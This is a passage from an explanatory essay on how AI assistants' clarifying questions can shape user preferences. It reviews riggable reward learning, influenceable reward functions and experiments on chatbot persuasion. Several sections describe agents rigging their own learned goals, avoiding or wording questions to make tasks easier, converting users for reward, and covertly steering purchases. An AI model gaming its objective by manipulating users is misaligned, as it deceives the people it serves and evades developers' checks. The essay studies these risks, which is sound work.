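A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which goal it learns. More exactly, from any point in the history, the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might learn must be the same for every policy (plan of action). When the parents' answers are independent, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable, but it isn't uninfluenceable. Consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother hears "banker" and is certain that banking is the goal, while one who asks the father hears "doctor" and is certain that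 medicine is. Both children could be in this environment, so the rule *η* would have to assign both banking and medicine to it, which no rule can do.

If a child asking a parent which career to choose already knows that the parents disagree and what each would say, the process is riggable. The child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

A riggable process can even make an agent accept a loss that is bad for every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. Asking the father would then be better for either career, since a banker would get 10 points instead of 9 and a doctor would get 1 instead of 0. But the choice of parent also determines the career. The child who asks the mother becomes a banker with 9 points, and the child who asks the father becomes a doctor with 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong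 and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an agent that acts optimally to accept such a certain loss. Any riggable process would lead to one if its possible goals were relabelled in a suitable way.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money on one square, a stethoscope on another, and a penalty of 0.1 for each move. Even when the agent already knew that the mother would say "banker", it went to ask her before collecting the money, because only her answer would make banking its goal for certain. It scored 9.5, while an agent that took her known opinion as its goal scored 9.9.

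When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent chose not to ask. Without asking, it gave each goal a 50% chance, so it valued taking the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have made medicine the goal, which was worth less than 1. By the parents' actual view, the agent's choice was worth −0.1. An assistant could similarly skip a question when it expects an answer that would make the task harder.

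### Reversing the goal without changing the average

An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it wants its opponent to win. The process is unriggable because swapping doesn't change the average: the agent has an even chance of wanting white to win whether it swaps or not. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

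A clarifying question could have the same effect. Users might want the quiet restaurant on half of all evenings and the noisy one on the other half, with the one they want always full. A confusingly worded question that makes people give the opposite of their real answer would let the assistant complete every booking. Users would still appear to choose each restaurant half the time, so a developer who checked only the overall split would see nothing wrong.

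### Two wordings in place of two parents

The career example can be applied to clarifying questions, though it wasn't designed for them, by replacing the two parents with two wordings of one question. Instead of asking the mother, the assistant asks whether the user would pay more for quiet, and instead of asking the father, it asks whether they would put up with noise to save money. The environment then includes how the user would answer each wording.

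A user with a firm preference expresses it under either wording of the question, so the assistant can learn the preference with either one. A user who says yes to whichever restaurant the assistant offers gives answers that change predictably with the wording. If the assistant takes that answer as its goal, it can choose the goal by choosing the wording. When 40% of users answer this way, the assistant can move the share of users who "want" the quiet restaurant from 30% to 70%, so the process is riggable even though it works properly for the other 60%.

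A reasonable objection to this comparison is that the child treats a parent's answer as settling the matter, while a well-designed assistant should treat a user's answer as evidence. It should allow for users who say yes to everything, just as it could allow for those who pick the first option listed. Of the users who agree to pay for quiet, 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, firmly prefer the quiet restaurant, and the other 57% would have agreed to the noisy one just as readily. An assistant that corrected for this would gain less from a leading question.

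But the correction doesn't provide a goal for the 57%. The rule *η* has to assign them one to make the process uninfluenceable, and their conflicting answers can't determine which. Somebody has to decide whether to treat these users as indifferent, give them the cheaper restaurant or do something else. If developers leave this decision to an assistant scored on completed bookings, it has an incentive to favour the restaurant with the online form.

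### Taking the choice of goal away from the assistant

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a remedy that works for any learning process, which they illustrate with an envelope. If the agent's goal is whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the goal is whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, the agent can write the message itself. But if the goal is what someone would have written an hour from now had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence it. It can still write its own message, but that message gives no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

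In general, the designer picks a default policy *π*, and the goal in each environment becomes the one the agent would have learned by following that policy:

*P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *π*, *μ*) × *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*)

where the sum runs over all complete histories. In the grid experiments, the default was to walk to the mother, so the goal was whatever she would have said, whether or not the agent asked her. This cured both the pointless question and the refusal to ask.

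For a clarifying question, the default could be a standard wording, such as "Which would you prefer, quiet at $45 or noisy at $30?" The assistant could still ask in other ways, but it would treat the reply only as evidence of how the user would have answered the standard question, so it would gain nothing from asking a leading one. Developers would have to know how answers to one wording predict answers to another, which they could estimate by giving the standard wording to a random sample of users.

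Designers would also have to settle the rules in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that even defining "asking" and "parent" precisely is hard. Fixing the rules in advance is awkward for an assistant, because users want to be able to correct it halfway through a task.

The remedy works best for users who already had an answer before they were asked, such as the one whose friend can't eat shellfish. For a user who says yes to everything, the default wording determines the goal, so the developer makes the choice instead of the assistant. A coin toss that the assistant couldn't affect would also meet the definition of uninfluenceable. Both the default wording and the coin toss remove the assistant's incentive to pick the convenient wording, but they don't reveal what the user wants.

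Comparing the user's choice with what they would have chosen without the agent is even harder when the user has never eaten Georgian food. Without the assistant, this user might never have considered it, which leaves no choice to compare against. Or they might have taken the first restaurant on a search page, in which case the choice depends on whoever ranked the results.

Like the training methods described earlier, *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) avoids the problem by fixing the user's goal before the assistant asks anything. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share a goal that only the human can see, and the assistant has to infer it from the human's actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the human's preference to differ in every round, but the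 whole sequence of preferences has to be fixed before play begins.

Without that restriction, their guarantees fail. In one of their proofs, the human has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the assistant scores a point when it identifies the current preference. If the two agree to ignore the rarest preference, they are right in at least two thirds of rounds. But an opponent who picks each new preference after watching the earlier rounds can limit them to half, so they score at least a sixth of a point less per round, however long they play. This is a worst case, since real users don't change their minds to defeat an assistant, but it shows that the usual guarantees depend on preferences not responding to the interaction.

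### When the user's preferences change along the way

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the user has one fixed goal. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. If developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

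The usual mathematical model of such choices is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, the assistant takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s*′, and a single reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the user's state of mind, *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action can now change both the world and the user, with probability

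*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

and each state of mind has its own reward function, *R*_θ. If these reward functions disagree about the best policy, the model alone can't determine what the assistant should do. Its designers have to choose whose judgement counts. The researchers compare eight ways of doing so and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
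| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | It pays to make the user easier to please later |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so it pays to win the user over by any means |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | It can lock in early preferences, or push the user into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help the user improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
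| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The user at the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the AI can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user, whom the designer considers right | The designer has to pick the version, and the AI may still push the user away from it |
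| ParetoUD | Every version of the user must find the AI at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

The example of Bob shows the trouble with real-time reward and final reward. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Under real-time reward, the AI loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one, so converting Bob increases its total reward if there are at least three steps. Under final reward, converting him earns the AI more even if there is only one step, because only the converted Bob judges it. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, since people rate responses after reading them.

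Judging the AI by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the AI has to keep him believing them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he is.

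How far ahead the AI plans also matters. Consider a fussy diner who gives each booking 7 points on average and would give 9 if they became easy-going. If changing them irritates them and lowers their ratings by 10 points in total, the assistant breaks even after five bookings and gains from then on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for users who can change once and not change back. If the changed user gives higher real-time rewards on average in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will gain from changing them. Planning only one step ahead removes that incentive but encourages clickbait, because the AI ignores the later loss of trust.

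ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It first rules out any policy that some version of the user would consider worse than the AI doing nothing. From the rest, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations.

In the dinner example, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. One version of a torn user might value the quiet restaurant at 10 and the noisy one at 6, while the other version reverses these values. Both value staying at home at zero. If doing nothing means not booking, both versions prefer either restaurant to staying at home, so ParetoUD lets the assistant book whichever it likes. If doing nothing means booking the noisy restaurant by default, switching to the quiet one would make one version worse off,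 so the assistant has to keep the default. ParetoUD is too permissive in the first case and too cautious in the second. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what doing nothing means in practice.

### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran build on this model but treat influence as unavoidable and try to limit it. They separate the assistant's action, such as booking a restaurant, from the way it presents information, frames options and asks for input. The AI's learned policy determines the action, while designers and institutions decide on the presentation. This would make it easier to identify the source of unwanted influence, but the two are hard to separate in current products. In Anthropic's question tool, for example, Claude words its own questions, so training that changes how it acts can also change how it asks.

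One of Kanwal and Tran's limits, reflective endorsement, requires that the user, looking back with their final preferences, would not be too dissatisfied with what happened. It has a weakness similar to that of final reward, because a user will look back on an evening in a noisy restaurant with approval if the assistant has talked them into liking such places. Kanwal and Tran combine this test with others, including limits on manipulation and on conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. Their framework is a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

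Users can also push back. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to engage with something but impulsively how long to spend on it. An algorithm that maximises engagement will offer them whatever holds their attention. If a tempting item holds a user for 20 minutes and a useful one for 10, the user has to turn down the tempting one more than half the time before offering the useful one increases engagement. This is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective.

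Users in Shirali's model don't have to look nearly as far ahead when they can easily show that they dislike an item by clicking a button that does nothing else for them. A clarifying question could have a similar button, marked "Ask me another way", which would let users object to a leading question without abandoning the task. But the model assumes that each user has a true interest that stays fixed during the session, and a user who hasn't yet formed a view may not notice that a question is leading.

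## Experiments on people who were questioned by AI systems

The most direct test of whether an AI system's questions change people's preferences found no change. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes, then compared their judgments with those of people who had answered no questions. Most other experiments have measured related effects, such as how carefully people check an assistant's work after answering its questions, or how easily a chatbot can steer them towards a particular book.

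### A test that found no shift

Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They recruited 388 people and gave each one of three subjects: which online articles they like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In some groups GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions, and in others it asked open-ended questions or made up examples for people to judge. A comparison group wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from the conversation or the paragraph. In most comparisons it predicted better from the conversations, and people generally found answering no more demanding than writing.

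The researchers tested whether the questions had influenced anyone by comparing, for each new case, the share of people who said yes after talking to GPT-4 with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The two shares were generally close, and they concluded that the questions had no effect.

This is useful evidence against a large push in one direction, but the test could easily have missed smaller or more varied effects because each combination of subject and method had only 20–30 participants. Suppose 75 people had talked to GPT-4 about a subject and 25 had written a paragraph. On a case that splits people evenly, the two groups would differ by 12 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance.

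Comparing the share of each group that said yes also hides changes that cancel out. If GPT-4's questions led 15% of people to switch from yes to no and another 15% to switch from no to yes, the share saying yes would stay the same, although 30% had changed their minds. Such changes are plausible because GPT-4 wrote new questions for each person and was instructed to make them informative, not to favour any answer, so there was no reason for the questions to push everyone the same way.

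The comparison group had also just put their preferences into words, which might have influenced them. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Li and colleagues suggest that people may not clearly and completely understand their own preferences, especially on technical subjects. No AI system had questioned this person, so an assistant that relies on the user's own description instead of asking questions can also end up with a preference the user doesn't stand by.

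Li and colleagues tested for effects on people's judgments of new cases. But an assistant arranging a dinner acts on the answer to its question, so the question's wording matters for the booking if another wording would have produced a different answer. Their study didn't compare equivalent wordings.

### Less checking after a question

Zheng and colleagues had 180 people each use an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as arranging the Chicago dinner, choosing earbuds or getting a smart lock installed. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before each response. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the request left open. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was whether to install it yourself or have it installed.

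The researchers prepared the assistant's advice in advance to control what it got wrong. Each person saw one response that met every requirement and two that each failed to meet one. If the assistant had asked about a part of the decision, its advice on that part always followed the person's answer, even in the responses that failed to meet a requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install a lock themselves might be recommended one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

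People who had answered questions accepted more of the advice and spent less time on it:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty responses | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
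| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the advice fitted these people's preferences better. They asked for a different option as a matter of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for people who had answered no questions. The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty responses, but didn't make them worse overall at telling the two apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

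Scrutiny fell most on the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of responses with a fault in one of those topics and 43% of responses with a fault in the remaining topic. Their requests for changes named the fault in 23% of cases when it was in a topic the assistant had asked about and 37% when it was in the remaining topic. People who had answered no questions named the fault in 38% of cases, so the questions seem to have had little effect on how alert people were to faults in the remaining topic.

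Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the advice may make people feel that this part of the decision is settled. Alternatively, people may read advice less critically when it matches their taste. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it received, and its advice on the topic it hadn't asked about followed a randomly chosen option. Adding a group whose advice ignored their answers would help separate them. People may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced them to the options.

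People sometimes accepted a faulty paragraph even when they had noticed the fault. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each fault and asked people whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had still accepted the paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. These figures depend on people's memory of what they had noticed, which the explanation might have influenced.

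These results don't show that the questions changed anyone's preferences, because everyone who got a question about a topic got the same question, and the researchers didn't ask again later. But they suggest that people are less likely to catch a mistake that starts with a clarifying question. If a leading question produces an answer that the user wouldn't otherwise have given, the user's best chance to notice is when they read the result, and users seem to read least carefully where the assistant has asked. Applying the results to leading questions is an inference, since the faults in the experiment broke fixed requirements. A restaurant chosen from the answer to a leading question might be harder to recognize as a mistake, because it breaks no requirement and matches what the user said.

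### Framing and defaults in chatbot conversations

The classic framing experiments used questionnaires, and a conversation might weaken or strengthen their effects. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested this by having a chatbot put six well-known choices to 1,648 people. Three tested framing, and the other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. For example, a professor could stay at one college or move to another, and the researchers varied which one was the current employer.

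Before each choice, the chatbot asked questions about an unrelated subject. Some people got easy questions such as "Do you like listening to pop music?" For others, the chatbot described the pay, ratings and number of shows of four musicians in relation to one another, and they had to compare the musicians and then remember the details of the fourth. People found this task much more demanding than the easy questions.

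Pilli and Nallur measured each effect with Cohen's *h*, a standard way to compare two percentages. The table uses the formula (1 + sin *h*)/2 to convert each *h* into the share of people who would choose an option under one version of the question if 50% chose it under the other. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Choice | What varied | After easy questions | After hard questions |
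|---|---|---|---|
| A certain or a risky plan | Description of the results | 60% | 83%* |
| Two restaurants | Distance in miles or in minutes | 64% | 57% |
| Car or public transport | Whether the question mentioned the environment | 61% | 77%* |
| Dividing a budget | Which option was already in place | 85%* | 86%* |
| An investment | Which option was already in place | 54% | 52% |
| A job at another college | Which option was already in place | 72%* | 77%* |

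Two of the three framing effects reappeared clearly, but only after the hard questions. Two of the three status quo effects reappeared whichever questions came first. The chatbot experiment may have had too few people to confirm the restaurant effect. After easy questions, that effect was about as large as the clear one found in an earlier study.

The results give some reason to worry that a long or confusing series of questions could make people more sensitive to the wording of the last one. But ordinary clarifying questions are much easier than the puzzle about musicians. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, only 17% of people agreed that answering the questions took extra effort.

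The status quo results matter more for everyday use, because assistants often ask people to confirm a guess. If an assistant says, "I've pencilled in the quiet place. Shall I keep it?", it has created a status quo that the user didn't choose. A user with no strong view may keep the booking only because it's already there, and the assistant may then record a preference for quiet.

Pilli and Nallur also gave language models each person's demographic details and the conversation so far, and asked the models to predict the person's choice. Success varied across choices, but the models reproduced the overall pattern of biases, including the stronger framing effects after hard questions. Models in the GPT-4 family did best, ahead of GPT-5. An assistant could use this ability either to avoid wordings that are likely to sway a user or to look for them.

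### Conversations without a persuasive aim

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations with an AI system changed people's opinions even when the system had not been instructed to persuade them, while people who didn't talk to it barely changed their views.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied people's values, which are more general than opinions. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes the city they live in now. After each dilemma, people filled in a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The systems were instructed to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other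 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire asked people to rate short descriptions of a person from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researchers turned the ratings into a score:

personal focus = average rating of personal values − average rating of social values

Personal values include achievement and independence, while social values include tradition and care for others. After the conversation, people's scores rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those of people who had only read the text, a difference of between a third and a half of the normal spread of scores between people. The three systems had similar effects, and people's ratings of the system didn't predict how much their own scores changed. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system, the groups no longer clearly differed.

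The conversations gave people about four more minutes to think about the dilemma, which may explain part of the change. Each conversation also began with a prewritten request for the main things to weigh, and the system started by supplying them, so it wasn't asking clarifying questions in the usual sense. Because the third dilemma was new, its results don't show whether people would have gone back to their original view of the second one.

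The timing of a question matters for any assistant that builds a profile of its user. A user who answers a question about restaurants after spending ten minutes discussing how to impress new colleagues may give status more weight than usual, and the assistant may apply that weighting to later dinners with family. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's priorities before the conversation or independently of it, or checking them again after a delay.

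### Deliberate steering

Chatbots can have larger or longer-lasting effects when they are instructed to change people's minds. Rahman and colleagues cite *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect.

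A chatbot can also influence people through framing, without false or openly partisan claims. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending. Some talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The framing changed people's budget choices even though the researchers controlled the content. Some people whose values clashed with the frame instead became more attached to their original preference.

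*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a chatbot that used questions about people's tastes to sell them a book. The 528 participants, all in the United Kingdom, talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant had instructions to ask about their preferences and, without lying, subtly steer them towards one of the novels, which the researchers chose at random for each person.

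Switching which book the assistant steered people towards changed the choices of about 36% of people. There was no neutral group, so this figure combines the effects of steering towards each book. If the two effects were equal, each changed the choices of about 18% of people compared with a neutral assistant. About 39% of people did not notice the steering, even though the instructions told everyone that the assistant was acting for a seller. Those who noticed were still more likely to choose the book the assistant favoured. The purchase was hypothetical, and the researchers picked two similar books so that few people would have a strong preference.

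One conversation shows how a question can create the reason for a recommendation. An assistant promoting *Norwegian Wood* asked a user about their taste in books, and the user said they liked fantasy and crime. The assistant admitted that this pointed towards *Kafka on the Shore*. It then said, "It's always exciting to venture outside our usual genres, don't you think?" The user agreed, and the assistant cited the user's "adventurous spirit" as a reason to choose *Norwegian Wood*. Few people would disagree that trying new things can be exciting, but the assistant treated this polite agreement as a preference that outweighed the user's stated taste for fantasy and crime.

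*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested steering with more options and stronger models. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each chose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000 and expected to receive it afterwards. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

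With an ordinary search engine that moved sponsored books to the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. Warning people in advance and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias.

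Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their chosen books by offering them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Everyone then learned which books the researchers had promoted and could choose again. In the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share barely changed in the search group.

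People kept promoted books as often as others, which the researchers interpret as a sign that persuasion produced genuine conviction. But in every group most people preferred a dollar to a book, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so many of them probably didn't care much which book they had chosen. The experiment is better evidence that a chatbot can direct weak preferences than that it can replace strong ones.

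### How persuasion differs from clarification

An assistant can ask the same question to clarify what a user wants or to persuade them. A librarian might ask "What do you usually like to read?" to find the right book, while a salesperson might ask it after deciding which book to sell. A clarifying assistant should recommend a different book if the user gives a different answer, whereas a persuasive one uses any answer to argue for the same book. Developers could test for persuasion by changing the user's answer in a copy of the conversation and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

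This test wouldn't detect a leading question. An assistant that asks "Would you put up with some noise to save $15 each?" may still book the quiet restaurant whenever the user says no, because the wording exerts its influence before the user answers. The experiments on persuasion therefore can't show how often this happens, or how large the effect is when nobody intends it.

In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books, connected them to the user's tastes and wrote much longer descriptions of them. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The researchers didn't control which techniques the chatbot used in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the techniques caused the choices. Developers could still check for uneven descriptions in multiple-choice clarifying questions,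 where the model often writes a short description of each option. Describing one option generously and another dully could influence the user even if the model doesn't openly recommend either.

The chatbot that only changed the order of the books is better evidence of what an ordinary assistant might do by accident. People using it chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This effect is much smaller than in the earlier example, where 80% of users with no preference picked whichever of two restaurants came first. People choosing books had more options to compare and could keep asking for others, and some surely knew what they wanted.

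### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to equivalent wordings of a clarifying question about a real task and then checked whether they still wanted the same thing later. Pilli and Nallur varied the wording, but the choices were invented and people made each one only once. Rahman and colleagues measured people's values again but didn't vary any questions. In the sweater study, Saracay and colleagues gave everyone the same ten questions, so they couldn't compare the effects of different wordings.

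The missing experiment could use people who are about to arrange a real dinner. The assistant would ask half of them, "Would you pay $15 more each for somewhere quiet?" and the other half, "Would you put up with some noise to save $15 each?" It would then make a booking based on the answer. A week later, everyone would answer a neutral question about two new restaurants with the same difference in noise and price, and they would answer another neutral question a week after that. The restaurants should be new because people might otherwise remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Both follow-up questions should come before the dinner because the dinner itself could change people's preferences.

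Suppose people are the same mix as in the earlier booking example, with 40% who say yes to whichever option the assistant offers and the rest evenly split, so that 70% choose the quiet restaurant under the first wording and 30% under the second. The retests would help to show what is going on with the 40%:

| What is true of the 40% | Share choosing quiet in the first retest, by original wording | People who change their answer between the two retests |
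|---|---|---|
| The question gave them a lasting preference | 70% and 30% | 0% |
| They already had a preference, evenly split, which the wording hid | 50% and 50% | 0% |
| They have no preference and answer neutral questions at random | 50% and 50% | 20% |

If the two groups still differed after a week, that would be good evidence that the question had constructed a preference, because random assignment makes the groups' earlier preferences alike on average. If the groups agreed and people gave the same answer twice, the retests probably revealed a preference that the first wording had hidden. If the groups agreed but many people changed their answers, those people probably had no definite preference.

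Real results would be less clear, since people make mistakes and the 40% could be a mixture. Both wordings might also construct the same preference, for example by making everyone think about noise when they would otherwise have chosen based on the menu. A third group that the assistant asks nothing at the start would help detect this. But even these people would have to answer a question eventually, and the neutral wording could influence them too.

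The experiment also needs a measure of regret, and the dollar that Salvi and colleagues offered is a useful model. After the second retest, the researchers could show people the wording they hadn't seen and let them change the booking. Some people should get the same chance without seeing the other wording, because a few would change their minds anyway. The researchers could also pick some people at random and offer them a dollar to switch. Someone who likes both restaurants equally should take the money, while someone who has come to want the quiet one should refuse it.

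If few users changed their booking, that wouldn't prove the original question was harmless. In choice blindness experiments, people defended faces they hadn't picked, and users might similarly defend a restaurant they chose only because of the question's wording. It would help to ask users again after the dinner, when they know what the restaurant was like, and compare their satisfaction across the original wordings.

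Researchers could also compare asking questions in a conversation with asking them on an ordinary form. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes a study with a suitable design. People watched a video and then answered the same misleading questions from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot that generated its own replies. Asking people both restaurant questions in each of these ways would show whether talking to an AI system adds to the effect of the wording.

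Such an experiment would need a lot of people. Salvi and colleagues recruited about 400 for each condition to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. Detecting a difference of five points takes about four times as many, and some people would drop out before the second retest. A company with a popular assistant could most easily recruit enough people. With users' consent, it could randomly vary the wording of questions its assistant already asks and invite a sample of users to answer again later.

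## Helping someone form a preference, and when that becomes control

Someone buying their first hiking boots can give an assistant their size, their budget and perhaps a colour. They probably can't say how wide the boots should be or how deep the lugs (the rubber blocks on the sole) should be, because they don't know boots differ in these ways. Saracay and colleagues use this example to argue that an AI assistant should explain these differences as well as ask clarifying questions. It should tell the buyer that some boots run narrow, and that lug depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. Until the buyer knows this, they can't answer a question about lugs, and they may not recognise the right pair even when the assistant recommends it.

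If an assistant keeps quiet about width and tread to avoid influencing the novice, they still end up with boots of some width, and whoever arranged the search page has in effect chosen it for them.

The example is favourable because the novice mostly lacks factual knowledge. They already want dry feet and a firm grip, and they learn from the explanation which boots provide these. If the explanation is wrong, they may find out when they first wear the boots on a muddy slope. But someone who has never eaten Georgian food can learn about the cheese bread and walnut sauces and still have no earlier wish that settles whether they want an adventurous dinner on Saturday. The assistant therefore has more influence over what they decide.

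### Questions, examples and explanations

CoPref, Saracay and colleagues' proposed model of users, borrows a scheme from economics to sort product features by what a buyer needs before they can form a preference. For a "search" feature, such as size, a question is enough. For an "experience" feature, the buyer has to see some examples. For a "credence" feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, they need a technical explanation. A feature's type can vary from person to person.

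Let *S*ₜ be the set of features on which the user has formed a preference by turn *t* of the conversation. The set starts almost empty. When the assistant mentions a feature in a suitable way, that feature joins the set and stays there. At the end, the user compares the recommended items only on the features in the set, so they can't choose well if the assistant has taught them little.

The evidence from people comes from the sweater study, in which participants who asked for examples or an explanation usually then stated a preference. Of the 25 participants, 44% asked for both kinds of help at some point. The researchers recruited them by word of mouth, and most were probably under 30. Everyone who asked for help received it, so the study can't show how many would have come up with a preference if the researchers had just repeated the question.

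To test assistants, Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark with 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues: clothes, films and books. Each simulated user is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the target. The table shows averages across the three catalogues.

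| Model | Preferences the user formed | Target among the five items | User picked the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 39% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 32% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 22% | 16% |

Given every preference at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3%, so searching wasn't the main difficulty for the stronger models. GPT-4.1 mini, the oldest model, did best because it used all its turns and showed more examples. GPT-5.2 typically ended the conversation after two or three turns and then searched far more, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm things they had already said clearly. None of the models volunteered technical explanations. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36%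 to 46%. That gain may be smaller with real shoppers, who are unlikely to absorb and remember dozens of features at once.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how much help people need. It treats a feature as a search feature only if the customer's past purchases included it much more often than its share of the catalogue would predict, so only 14 of the 100 simulated clothes shoppers can answer a plain question about price. None can say whether they want something waterproof until they have seen examples, and no simulated reader can name a preferred author without an explanation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when users could answer every question and 27.7% under these rules, and some of that drop comes from simulated users who can't answer questions most shoppers could answer.

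### What a fixed target leaves out

The more serious problem with CoPref is the fixed target. Suppose one assistant explains that deep lugs grip well in mud but feel clumsy on pavement, and another says that serious hikers choose deep lugs. A real novice who mostly walks on paved paths might buy unsuitable boots after the second explanation. In CoPref, both explanations have the same effect because both mention lug depth, and the user comes to want whatever depth the target has. CoShop can therefore penalise an assistant for teaching too little, but it cannot represent an assistant that builds the wrong preference.

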